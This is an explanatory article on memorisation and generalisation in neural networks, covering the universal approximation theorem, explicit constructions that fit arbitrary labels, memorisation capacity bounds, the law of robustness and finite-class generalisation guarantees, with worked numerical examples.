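# Generalisation and memorisation in neural networks: what universal approximation implies about overfitting

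## What does it mean for a network to memorise or to generalise?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train a network by running examples through it and adjusting the weights until its outputs match the answers recorded for those examples. They then want it to give good answers on new inputs, such as photographs nobody has labelled or patients who have not yet come to the clinic. A network that does this generalises. A network can also match its training examples by storing their answers more or less one by one, which is called memorisation, and its outputs on those examples can be identical to those of a network that generalises.

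### A network, its data and its training

The simplest useful network has one hidden layer, a row of units standing between the input and the output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function to the result. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of what the units produce:

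f(x) = c + Σⱼ aⱼ · max(wⱼ·x + bⱼ, 0)

The numbers a, b, c and w are the weights, and they determine which function the network computes. For example, the two-unit network max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) returns x for every number x, because at least one of the two terms is always zero and the other, with its sign, equals x. Changing the middle minus sign to a plus, which alters a single weight, makes the network compute the absolute value of x instead. A network's hypothesis class is the set of all functions it can compute as its weights vary. Deep networks stack several such layers, each feeding the next, and Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, also treat them as one large family of functions, from which the weights select one.

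Training needs a labelled dataset S, a list of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) of inputs and correct answers. It also needs a loss ℓ(f(x), y), a number that measures how bad the output f(x) is when the right answer is y. For numerical answers, the loss is often the squared difference. For categories, it can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the share of mistakes.

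Gradient descent then fits the network by computing the direction in which a change of weights would raise the average loss fastest, moving the weights a small step the opposite way, and repeating. A small enough step always lowers the loss unless the slope is already zero, as Tsemo shows in *The algebra and the geometry aspect of Deep learning* (2025). The procedure uses only the examples in the dataset.

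### Four averages and a gap

Suppose that some source D, a probability distribution, produces pairs of inputs and answers. For a network f, the following quantities matter:

- Training loss, L(f; S) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), is the average loss on the examples that training fitted.
- Population loss, L(f; D) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], is the expected loss on a fresh pair (x, y) from the source. Nobody can observe it directly, since nobody knows D.
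- Test loss, or held-out loss, L(f; T), is the average loss on a set T of examples that played no part in training or in choosing the model. It serves as an estimate of the population loss.
- Validation loss, L(f; V), is the average loss on examples kept out of the fitting but used to choose between models or to decide when to stop. Lecturers at Georgia Tech teach that a test set turns into a validation set as soon as it influences such a choice, and that its verdict then errs on the optimistic side.
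- The generalisation gap is L(f; D) − L(f; S), population loss minus training loss. In practice researchers estimate it by test loss minus training loss.

The names vary across the literature. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses "generalization error" as another name for the gap, whereas *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses it for the population loss. A network with a training loss of 0.20 and a population loss of 0.21 has a generalisation error of 0.01 in the first book and 0.21 in the second.

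These definitions assume that the training examples and the new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. "The same distribution" means that future inputs come in the same proportions as past ones and relate to their labels in the same way. "Independently" means that drawing one example does not change the odds for the next, which is not true of a photo collection with five near-copies of every picture. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call the two conditions together a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. The assumption often fails. Tsemo gives the example of a diagnostic model trained on past patients and then applied to patients with a new variant of the disease, as happened with COVID-19. Lecturers at the University of Edinburgh tell students it is "a big assumption, that's usually wrong". Without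 something like it, though, past examples would carry no information about future ones, and the population loss would not be one definite number.

Under this assumption, the training loss is a good estimate of the population loss for a function fixed before looking at the data, because the training examples are draws from D. But training picks weights that give a low loss on those same examples, so the training loss is usually below the population loss and the gap is positive. This is why people hold examples back to estimate the population loss.

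### A lookup table and a rule

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a dataset small enough to check by hand. Inputs and labels are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps round at 19, so 18 + 1 = 0. The training set has three input-label pairs: (4, 4), (8, 8) and (11, 11). The rule f(x) = x fits them, and so does the cubic f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), because the added product is zero at the three training inputs and nowhere else. A lookup table that returns the stored label for each training input and 0 for any other input also fits.

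| Input | Lookup table | f(x) = x | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (training) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 (training) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 11 (training) | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 0 (new) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 (new) | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 (new) | 0 | 10 | 17 |

All three have a training loss of zero. If the true label always equals the input and all nineteen inputs are equally likely, the rule f(x) = x also has a population loss of zero. The lookup table is wrong on 15 of the 19 inputs (it gets 0 right by accident). The cubic is wrong on 16, one more than the table, so a function given by a formula doesn't necessarily generalise. If the true labels had followed the cubic instead, f(x) = x would have been wrong on 16 of the 19 inputs. The three training pairs fit both labellings equally well, so only the label of a new input can show which is correct.

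A lookup table does not necessarily generalise better with more data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of using a papaya's colour and softness to predict whether it is tasty. Their predictor predicts the recorded result for any papaya that exactly matches one already tasted, and "not tasty" for all others. Colour and softness vary continuously, so a new papaya practically never matches an old one exactly. If half of all papayas are tasty, the predictor has a training loss of 0 but a population loss of 1/2, no better than tossing a coin, even after ten thousand papayas.

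We can use the same toy data to define "memorise" precisely. If we delete the pair 8, 8 from the training set and rebuild the lookup table, it returns 0 for 8, but a straight line fitted to the two remaining pairs still returns 8. The table was right about 8 only because it had stored that pair, while the line fits a pattern the pair shares with the others. Researchers measure this dependence on a single example as counterfactual memorisation, which is the average accuracy on the example for models trained with it, minus the average accuracy for models trained without it. For the pair 8, 8, this is 1 for the table and 0 for the line.

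By this standard, reproducing a training example is not enough to count as memorising it. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the case of a language model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The sentence may well be in the training text, but the name is such a common placeholder that the model would probably have produced it anyway. Retraining a large model without each sentence in turn takes too much computation, so they instead checked whether the continuation is also likely after many unrelated openings. In the largest Llama and OPT models they examined, this was true of between 55 and 90 per cent of the sequences that an older criterion would label as memorised. The check only approximates retraining, and on the 50 passages where they did both, the two scores had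 a correlation of 0.71. Still, the result suggests that a loose definition can overstate memorisation a good deal.

### Interpolation and overfitting

A network interpolates its training data when it fits every example exactly, or to within numerical precision. (In everyday use, "interpolate" means to fill in between known points, as opposed to extrapolating beyond them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) covers the debate about that sense.) Interpolation is different from overfitting, which means fitting the training data in a way that raises the loss on new data.

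Older texts often equate memorising the training data with generalising poorly. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, quotes a standard textbook that calls any model without training errors overfit and warns that it "will typically generalize poorly". She traces this habit partly to statisticians' earlier focus on how well a function predicts fresh, noisy measurements at the training inputs. In that setting, the textbook is right whenever there is noise. If the noise has variance σ², the true function has an expected squared error of σ² on the fresh measurements. A function that repeats the old measurements has an expected squared error of 2σ², because the noise in the old values and the noise in the new ones each add σ². This calculation doesn't apply at a new input, where there is no old measurement to repeat.

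Other learning methods were already known to predict well on new data despite fitting their training data perfectly. In many problems, random forests and AdaBoost, which both combine many simple predictors, reach their best performance on new data with such a fit, as *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) recounts. Bartlett and colleagues call this "benign overfitting", using "overfitting" literally to mean a very close fit. Curth objects that the word already implies harm and prefers "benign interpolation", as do Sterkenburg and colleagues.

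The papaya example shows that a function can memorise without overfitting. Suppose that one recorded verdict in ten is wrong, at random, both in the newcomer's notes and in all future records. The best possible predictor then has a population loss of 0.1. A function could follow the true rule everywhere except at the exact papayas in the notes, where it repeats the recorded verdict, mistakes included. Its training loss is 0, so it interpolates, and its population loss is 0.1, so its generalisation gap is also 0.1. It has memorised the mistaken verdicts, but no function does better on new papayas, so calling this overfitting would make the word meaningless. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that, in general, with a share q of unavoidable errors, any interpolating function has a gap of at least q, however much data there is.

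A small gap can also be misleading. In the nineteen-number example, the function that always answers 0 is wrong on all three training pairs and on 18 of the 19 possible inputs. Its training loss is 1 and its population loss is about 0.95, so the gap is slightly negative even though the function is nearly useless. This is underfitting, a failure to fit even the training data. Almost anyone would choose a classifier with no training errors and 5 per cent errors on new data over one with 20 per cent errors on both, although the first has the larger gap.

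### The case for expecting overfitting

There is a simple argument that large networks should be expected to overfit. A large enough network can fit any finite set of examples, whatever the labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the network has found anything that holds beyond those examples.

Versions of this expectation appear well outside learning theory. *Extreme Mass Ratio Inspirals* (2026), an astrophysics paper, moves within a few paragraphs from the universal approximation theorem to the danger of overfitting, and then to an independent test set as the remedy. As *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the theorem, one hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes. *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the strong form of the expectation.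 Classical measures of capacity count roughly how many different labellings of a dataset a hypothesis class can fit, and by those measures even a simple network looked far too flexible to avoid overfitting.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, rejects the last step. He argues that a learner able to overfit need not tend to do so, and that a very flexible family of functions does no harm if the learner prefers the simpler ones among those that fit. Such a preference is an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour one function over another when both match the data. The lookup table and the straight line differed in their inductive bias.

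*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) separates three questions that the argument conflates: which functions a network can represent, which one training selects, and why that function does or does not hold up on new data. Each step of the argument therefore needs its own test. A proof can settle whether a network can fit any dataset. How little a perfect fit reveals depends on how many other functions fit equally well and how they behave away from the training data. Whether to expect overfitting depends on which of these functions training returns, and a theorem about the whole hypothesis class does not determine that.

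## What does the universal approximation theorem say, and can a network fit any dataset?

The argument for expecting overfitting assumes that a large enough network can fit any finite set of examples. People usually justify this assumption with the universal approximation theorem, which is about continuous functions rather than datasets. The assumption is true, with a few exceptions, but deriving it from the theorem takes an extra step. A direct proof doesn't need the theorem and also gives the size of the network.

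### The theorem

In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Cybenko (1989) proved the most cited version of the theorem. It covers networks with one hidden layer and a continuous sigmoidal activation, meaning a function σ that tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞. Each network input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, so the set of possible inputs is a d-dimensional cube. The result is as follows.

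For every continuous function g on the cube and every tolerance ε > 0, there are a number of units m and weights aⱼ, wⱼ and bⱼ such that, for every x in the cube,

|g(x) − Σⱼ aⱼ · σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)| < ε, with the sum running over j = 1, …, m.

The theorem fixes the function and the tolerance before the number of units, m, so m may depend on both. A more complicated function or a tighter tolerance can require more units, and no single network size has to work for all functions. The same network satisfies the inequality at every point of the cube, not just on average, but the inequality doesn't cover inputs outside the cube. Cybenko adds that the result requires there to be no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights.

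Cybenko's proof works by contradiction and does not build a network. Suppose that sums of units could not get close to some continuous function. Then, by the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result in functional analysis, the points of the cube can be weighted, positively in some places and negatively in others, so that the weighted outputs of every possible unit sum to zero. Multiplying a unit's input weights by a huge number turns it into a step, equal to 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. The weighting must therefore sum to zero over every piece of the cube that a flat cut can slice off. Cybenko shows that only a weighting of zero everywhere does this, which contradicts the supposition.

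Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, independently reached the same conclusion for any non-decreasing activation that runs from 0 to 1, even one with jumps. Hornik (1991) then showed that any continuous, bounded and non-constant activation is enough. None of these results covers the ReLU, which is unbounded. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, showed that, leaving aside some very badly behaved activations, a network with one hidden layer is a universal approximator if and only if its activation is not a polynomial.

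Polynomial activations fail because adding units cannot raise the degree of the function a network computes. With the activation t², for example, each unit computes a quadratic function of its input, and a sum of quadratics is still a quadratic. With a smooth, non-polynomial activation σ and a single input x, however, a network can approximate every power of x. If two units have input weights that differ by a small amount h, their difference divided by h approaches the derivative of σ(wx + b) with respect to w as h shrinks. Differentiating k times and then setting w to zero leaves xᵏ times a constant, and because σ is not a polynomial, some choice of b makes that constant non-zero. Networks can therefore approximate every polynomial, and Weierstrass proved in the nineteenth century that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval. Dividing by a small h makes the output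 weights very large, which the theorem allows.

The constants b are essential too. Leshno and colleagues give the example of units that compute sin(wx) with no constant inside. Every sum of such units is an odd function (its value at −x is minus its value at x), so it cannot approximate the cosine, however many units it has.

### Building a function out of bumps

With ReLU units and a single input, one can build the approximation by hand. Pick a centre c and a half-width h, and combine three units:

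T(x) = (1/h) · [max(x − c + h, 0) − 2·max(x − c, 0) + max(x − c − h, 0)]

T is a tent-shaped bump of height 1. To the left of c − h, all three units are zero. Between c − h and c, the first unit raises T from 0 to 1. At c, the second unit switches on with twice the slope and a minus sign, so T falls as steeply as it rose. At c + h, the third unit cancels the remaining slope, and T stays at 0.

A sum of bumps can approximate a function g between 0 and 1. The bumps have centres a distance h apart, and each is multiplied by the value of g at its centre. The sum connects the values of g at neighbouring centres with straight lines. For g(x) = x² and h = 0.1, the sum of eleven bumps is within 0.0025 of g everywhere on the interval, and halving h cuts the largest error to a quarter.

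With d inputs, bumps need a second hidden layer. Build one tent for each coordinate, T₁ to T_d, and feed them into a further unit that computes max(T₁ + … + T_d − (d − 1), 0). This equals 1 at the centre, where every tent is 1, and 0 wherever even one of the tents is 0. NYU Tandon's *Chapter 2* (2022), a set of lecture notes, does the same with step-shaped units, which tile the cube with small boxes. (The theorem itself needs only one hidden layer, but the proofs for that case are harder to picture.)

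The number of boxes in this construction grows as 1/ε^d, so a tolerance of 0.1 with ten inputs already takes about ten billion boxes. The notes contrast this with Andrew Barron's theorem for functions without too much rapid oscillation. Barron assigns each such function a number C that measures its oscillation, and about C²/ε² units then bring the average error down to ε, with no explicit dependence on d. Networks of a practical size can therefore approximate some functions well, but not every continuous function.

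### From functions to finite datasets

If no input appears in a training set with two different labels, some continuous function passes through every training example. For instance, we can put a bump on each training input, narrow enough to miss all the other training inputs, and make its height equal to the label. Applied to this function, the theorem gives a network with one hidden layer that comes within ε of the right label on every training example. If the labels are 0 and 1 and ε is below 1/2, rounding the network's output classifies every example correctly.

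The sum of bumps is a network with two hidden layers and 3d + 1 units per example, and it fits the data exactly. In effect, it is the lookup table from the previous section, stored in the network's weights.

The condition about labels is necessary. If the same input appears once with the label 0 and once with the label 1, no function fits both. The best prediction under squared loss is 0.5, which leaves a loss of 0.25 on each example.

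Networks with one hidden layer can also fit any set of training labels exactly, not just within any given tolerance. *Chapter 1* of the NYU Tandon notes gives roughly the following argument. A network's outputs on the n training inputs form a vector of n numbers. Adding two networks adds their vectors, and scaling a network scales its vector, so the vectors that networks can produce form a linear subspace of n-dimensional space. By the theorem, this subspace comes arbitrarily close to every vector. Only the whole space does that, just as no line or plane comes arbitrarily close to every point in three-dimensional space. Networks can therefore produce every vector of labels exactly, and n suitably chosen units are enough because n independent vectors span an n-dimensional space.

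The result for finite datasets is at least as old as the theorem. Hornik and colleagues showed in their 1989 paper that a network with n hidden units can reproduce any labels on n distinct inputs. Cybenko credits Nils Nilsson with an earlier proof that a network with one internal layer can split any finite set of points into any two groups.

### An exact fit with 2n + d weights

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave a construction that needs nothing beyond school algebra. Their network has one hidden layer of n ReLU units, all of which look at the input along the same direction v:

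f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · max(v·x − tⱼ, 0)

The network has 2n + d weights, which are the d components of the direction v, the n thresholds tⱼ and the n output weights aⱼ. The construction has three steps.

1. Choose v so that the projections zᵢ = v·xᵢ of the training inputs are all different, and number the examples from the smallest projection to the largest. Such a direction always exists if the inputs are distinct, and a random one works with probability 1.
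2. Place one threshold just below each projection, so that t₁ < z₁ < t₂ < z₂ < … < tₙ < zₙ.
3. Solve for the output weights. Only unit 1 is active on example 1, so the label of that example fixes a₁. Units 1 and 2 are active on example 2, and since a₁ is already known, the label fixes a₂. Each further example brings in exactly one new unit and one new unknown.

The system of equations is triangular with non-zero diagonal entries, so it has exactly one solution whatever the labels are.

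Three examples might have projections 1, 2 and 3 and labels 1, 0 and 1, with the thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

- At z = 1, the output is 0.5·a₁. It has to be 1, so a₁ = 2.
- At z = 2, the output is 1.5·a₁ + 0.5·a₂ = 3 + 0.5·a₂. It has to be 0, so a₂ = −6.
- At z = 3, the output is 2.5·a₁ + 1.5·a₂ + 0.5·a₃ = 5 − 9 + 0.5·a₃. It has to be 1, so a₃ = 10.

The network 2·max(z − 0.5, 0) − 6·max(z − 1.5, 0) + 10·max(z − 2.5, 0) therefore has a training loss of exactly zero. If the labels had been 0, 1 and 1, the same direction and thresholds would have worked with output weights 0, 2 and −4. The labels affect only the output weights, so meaningless labels are no harder to fit than meaningful ones.

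The number of weights needed is modest for real datasets. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. If the ten categories are coded as the numbers 0 to 9, 103,072 weights are enough to fit any labelling of these images. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had at least 1.2 million weights. Zhang and colleagues also describe a deeper version, in which k layers of about n/k units each can also fit any labelling.

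### What the theorem leaves open

These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. Leshno and colleagues write that their paper "does not concern learning". Hornik and colleagues conclude that any failure of a network in practice must come from "inadequate learning", too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not determine. They treat overfitting as a problem the theorem leaves unsolved, and point to separate work by White on how fast the number of units may grow with the number of examples without overfitting.

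The constructions do not resemble training either. According to *Chapter 1*, they tell us very little about how large a network must be for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, to succeed. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) proves one result that links the constructions to training. If training starts at a small enough distance ε from weights that fit the data perfectly, it quickly reaches a point with a training loss of order ε⁴, assuming the loss is differentiable there. But ordinary training starts from random weights, and the result gives no reason to think that those lie near a perfect fit. Experiments provide the evidence that training does reach such fits in practice, even for random labels.

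The theorem also does not determine the network's values between the data points. It starts from a known function g and guarantees a network close to g everywhere on the cube. With a dataset, we know g only at n points, and each continuous function that passes through them has some network close to it. The three points in the worked example can also be fitted by moving the thresholds to 0, 1 and 2, which gives output weights of 1, −2 and 2, or by the expression (z − 2)².

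| Projected input z | Thresholds 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | Thresholds 0, 1, 2 | (z − 2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 (new) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 (new) | −2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 (new) | 43 | 8 | 64 |

The two ReLU networks have the same number of units and the same training loss, yet one swings between 2 and −2 where the other stays between 0 and 1. The swings grow with more data. If we continue the pattern with projections 1 to 99, alternating labels and thresholds halfway between the points, the output just past the last point, at z = 99.5, is 100, although every label is 0 or 1. The output weights also depend on the spacing, and would all be a thousand times larger if the projections were 0.001 apart instead of 1. The construction proves only that some perfect fit exists. The fit it produces is a bad one, but a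 trained network might look nothing like it.

### Fitting one dataset does not require universality

The expression (z − 2)² in the table is a network with one hidden unit and the activation t². By the theorem of Leshno and colleagues, networks with this activation are not universal approximators. For example, they cannot approximate |z| arbitrarily well on an interval around zero, however many units they have. Yet a single unit fits this dataset perfectly. More generally, networks whose activation is a polynomial of degree n − 1 can fit any labels on n distinct inputs, because the inputs can be projected onto a line where they remain distinct, and a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 can then match all n labels.

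The three-unit ReLU network is also far from universal, because its graph along the direction v has at most three bends and so can't follow a function with a hundred wiggles. But a network of this size can fit any three examples with any labels. Zhang and colleagues note that fitting any labels doesn't even require hidden layers. If each input has at least as many numbers as there are examples, and the inputs are linearly independent, a weighted sum of those numbers can fit any labelling.

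Given enough units, universality is therefore sufficient but not necessary for fitting a dataset. This means universality is not what puts neural networks at risk of overfitting. Polynomials, linear models with many inputs and lookup tables can also fit arbitrary labels, so the universal approximation theorem is not a special reason to distrust neural networks.

### How large does the network have to be?

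The memorisation capacity of a network architecture is the largest n for which it can fit every labelling of every set of n distinct inputs. The VC dimension, a classical measure of capacity, is the largest n for which the architecture can fit every labelling of at least one set of n inputs, using two labels. Memorisation capacity can't exceed the VC dimension, because an architecture that can fit every labelling of every set of n inputs can do so for at least one set.

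A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can fit any n data points with about n units, and in the worst case it needs that many. Yun and colleagues prove the lower limit by counting straight pieces. Along any line through the input space, the output of a network with m ReLU units has at most m + 1 straight pieces, but fitting n points on that line with alternating labels takes nearly n pieces.

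A second hidden layer reduces the number of units needed, because it can bend each of the pieces again. Yun and colleagues show that two hidden layers of 2√n units each can fit any n examples with numerical labels, so two layers of 200 units suffice for 10,000 examples. They also prove that the number of units required cannot grow more slowly than √n. With 70 units in each layer, for example, some datasets of 10,000 examples cannot be fitted, whatever the weights. For classification, they calculate that hidden layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units could fit a million images in a thousand categories, about the size of the ImageNet collection. Many networks in practical use are larger than this. The two-layer network still has more than n weights, though, because two layers of 2√n units have 4n connections between them.

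The worst case for a single hidden layer also requires the inputs to be awkwardly placed, such as all on one line. *Chapter 1* explains that 4·⌈n/d⌉ units are enough for n inputs of d numbers each if the inputs are in general position, meaning that no flat surface contains more than d of them. A flat surface passes through any d of the points, and four ReLU units can output the right labels for those points within a thin slab around the surface, and zero at all the other training points. For 50,000 inputs of 3,072 numbers each, this comes to 68 hidden units. The number of weights again doesn't fall by a comparable amount, because each unit has 3,072 of them.

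### Fewer weights than examples

Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that if the inputs are completely arbitrary, the number of weights needed to fit n arbitrary labels grows in proportion to n. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir showed in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) that √n weights are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the inputs are bounded and at least some minimum distance δ apart. Their network is 12 units wide and roughly √n layers deep.

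The network stores many labels in one weight. It first projects the inputs onto a line, spaced so that each has a different whole-number part, and divides the line into about √n intervals. For each interval, it holds two very long integers, one made by stringing together the inputs in that interval and the other by stringing together their labels. If an interval contains the inputs 17, 42 and 58, with labels 3, 9 and 7, the two integers are 174258 and 397. Given the input 42, the network selects these two integers and reads the first one two digits at a time. The second pair of digits matches, so the network outputs the second digit of 397, which is 9. Vardi and colleagues do this in binary, with layers of ReLU units that extract one bit after another.

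This network is a compressed lookup table, and it has few weights partly because each one stores many bits. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign two labels to n inputs, and a network needs a different setting of its weights for each of them. A network with W weights of B bits each has at most 2^(W·B) settings, so W·B must be at least n. To fit a million arbitrary binary labels with 1,000 weights, each weight must have at least 1,000 bits. Vardi and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off and show that their construction is close to the optimum. Computers normally store each weight with 32 bits or fewer, so on a real machine the total number of bits limits what a network can fit. At 16 bits per weight, a million arbitrary binary labels require at least 62,500 weights. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training could find such high-precision weights. It seems unlikely, given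 how precisely each digit has to be set.

In *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, Yang and Yang (2026) extend the construction to networks of many different shapes. They find that a network of width W and depth L needs W²L² to be of the order of n to memorise n examples, up to logarithmic factors. This assumes that the minimum distance between inputs shrinks no faster than a power of 1/n and that the number of different labels grows no faster than a power of n. Ignoring constants, a million examples then require W·L to be about 1,000, as in 100 layers of 10 units or 10 layers of 100 units. The number of weights is roughly W²L, which equals n/L, so the deeper, narrower network uses fewer. This advantage disappears if the minimum distance shrinks exponentially with n, because W²L itself must then be of the order of n, and the number of weights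 is again proportional to the number of examples.

### Real datasets and built-in symmetries

All these theorems cover the worst case, in which an opponent may choose the inputs and labels after seeing the architecture. In practice, as Dirksen, Finke and Genzel (2024) point out in *Memorization With Neural Nets*, engineers have the data before they choose the network. Dirksen and colleagues therefore study how large a network has to be for one given dataset with two classes. They measure difficulty by the number of balls needed to cover each class without getting too close to the other. One big ball can cover thousands of examples far from the border between the classes, but balls near the border have to be small. The required size of the network depends on this covering, on how far apart the classes are and on how spread out the examples in each ball are, but not directly on n. It can stay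 finite even for infinitely many points. If every example needs its own ball, as can happen with arbitrary labels, the number of units grows slightly faster than n, whereas the best worst-case theorems need only about √n units.

Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, extend this to convolutional networks, a type of network for images that applies the same small set of weights at every position. They study networks whose output does not change when the image shifts. No network of this kind, whatever its size, can fit a training set that labels an image "cat" and a shifted copy "dog", so these networks are an exception to the rule that a large enough network can fit any labels. But if such a network fits an image, it also fits every shifted copy with the same label. When Dirksen and colleagues added shifted copies so that each image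 appeared in four positions, an ordinary network built by their method needed nearly four times as many units in its second layer as the invariant network needed filters.

They also ran their construction on two real image datasets and counted the filters needed to fit a growing share of the examples. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the count rose slowly until the network fitted about 90 per cent of the examples, after which each additional example took roughly one more filter. On CIFAR-10, this one-for-one growth began at around 40 per cent. The percentages are specific to this construction, which doesn't look for the smallest possible network, and a trained network could behave differently. Even so, the experiment gives some idea of how much of a real dataset can share units, and how much of it a method like this has to store one example at a time.

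### Smooth fits need more weights

Fitting a dataset smoothly takes many more weights than just fitting it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. If the constant is small, slightly altering an image can't change the answer by much. Their law of robustness applies to n examples with d input numbers each, scaled so that typical inputs have a length of about 1. Any function with p weights that fits the training labels with an error below their noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors.

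When p is close to n, the bound is about √d, so the fit must be steep somewhere. The bound falls to a constant only when p reaches about n·d. For 50,000 inputs of 3,072 numbers, that is roughly 154 million weights, about 1,500 times as many as in the construction of Zhang and colleagues. With only 103,072 weights, the Lipschitz constant would have to be at least about 39, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. To within an order of magnitude, n·d weights are also enough, because one can place a wide, gentle bump on each training input, and storing the n centres takes n·d numbers.

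The law holds only if the labels contain some noise and the inputs are spread out in many directions, roughly as points on a high-dimensional sphere are. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so 154 million is probably too high for CIFAR-10. The weights also must not be astronomically large, which excludes the digit-packing network of Vardi and colleagues. Even a smooth function can generalise poorly.

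Within those limits, the law gives reason to doubt that having more weights than examples only makes room for more bad fits. Near the minimum size needed to fit the data, every perfect fit to noisy labels is steep. Smooth fits become possible only when the network is many times larger than that minimum, although the law does not establish whether training will find one.

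## Why does a perfect fit to the training data say so little about new data?

The two three-unit networks in the earlier table fit the same three training points exactly, but at the new input 4 one gives 7 and the other gives 2. Adding a fourth unit, a·max(z − 3, 0), leaves the outputs at the training inputs 1, 2 and 3 unchanged but adds a to the output at 4, so a suitable a produces any prediction there. The training loss is zero for every value of a, so it can't be used to choose between these predictions.

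### Fit as evidence

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose someone wants to know whether the labels in a dataset follow a pattern or came from coin tosses, and trains a learner that reaches zero training loss on any labels. The learner is certain to fit perfectly in both cases, so a perfect fit is not evidence for either explanation.

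A perfect fit can be informative when the learner is limited to a restricted class of rules. Suppose the papaya taster may only use rules of the form "tasty if the softness is below t". With 20 papayas of different softness, raising t changes the predicted labels one papaya at a time, so these rules can produce only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible labellings. If the labels were decided by coin tosses, the probability that some rule would fit them all would be about 1 in 50,000, so a perfect fit is strong evidence of a pattern.

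### A guarantee for finite classes

A short proof turns this into a guarantee about new data. Take a class H with finitely many functions, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and a learner that returns a function from H with no mistakes on n independent training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the population loss of that function (here, its expected share of mistakes) is at most

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n,

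where |H| is the number of functions in the class. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes, explain the idea: a bad function will probably make a mistake somewhere in a long training set, and that rules it out. The proof has three steps.

1. Call a function bad if its population loss is above ε. It gets a random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, and all n examples right with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
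2. There are at most |H| bad functions. The probability that at least one of them gets every example right is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is below |H|·e^(−εn).
3. Setting |H|·e^(−εn) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. If no bad function has survived, the learner must have returned a good one.

For 2²⁰ functions, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is (13.86 + 3.00)/1,000, or about 1.7 per cent. Doubling the size of the class adds only 0.07 percentage points. Here δ is the risk of drawing an unrepresentative training set. Sterkenburg (2023) points out in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that such guarantees describe how reliable the procedure is before the data come in and don't, strictly speaking, give a probability that the function it then selects is good.

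A class that can produce all 2ⁿ labellings of the n training inputs has at least 2ⁿ functions, so the bound is at least ln 2 + ln(1/δ)/n. That is above 69 per cent however large n is, while tossing a coin would be wrong only half the time. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the construction with 2n + d weights needs 103,072 weights. At 32 bits each, they have about 2^3,300,000 possible settings, so the bound comes to about 46, for a loss that can't exceed 1.

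A function can predict new data well even when the bound is useless, because the proof adds up the chances that each bad function in the class fits the training data, including functions that training would never return. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about the classical theory in general: it guarantees a small generalisation gap only when the class is simple, but a learner can generalise without a guarantee.

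### Why the class has to come first

The bound depends on the number of functions in the class, not on their form. A million bizarre functions give the same bound of 1.7 per cent as a million simple ones. Judea Pearl noticed this in 1978, and Sterkenburg quotes his remark that the role of simplicity in such results "was only incidental to the analysis".

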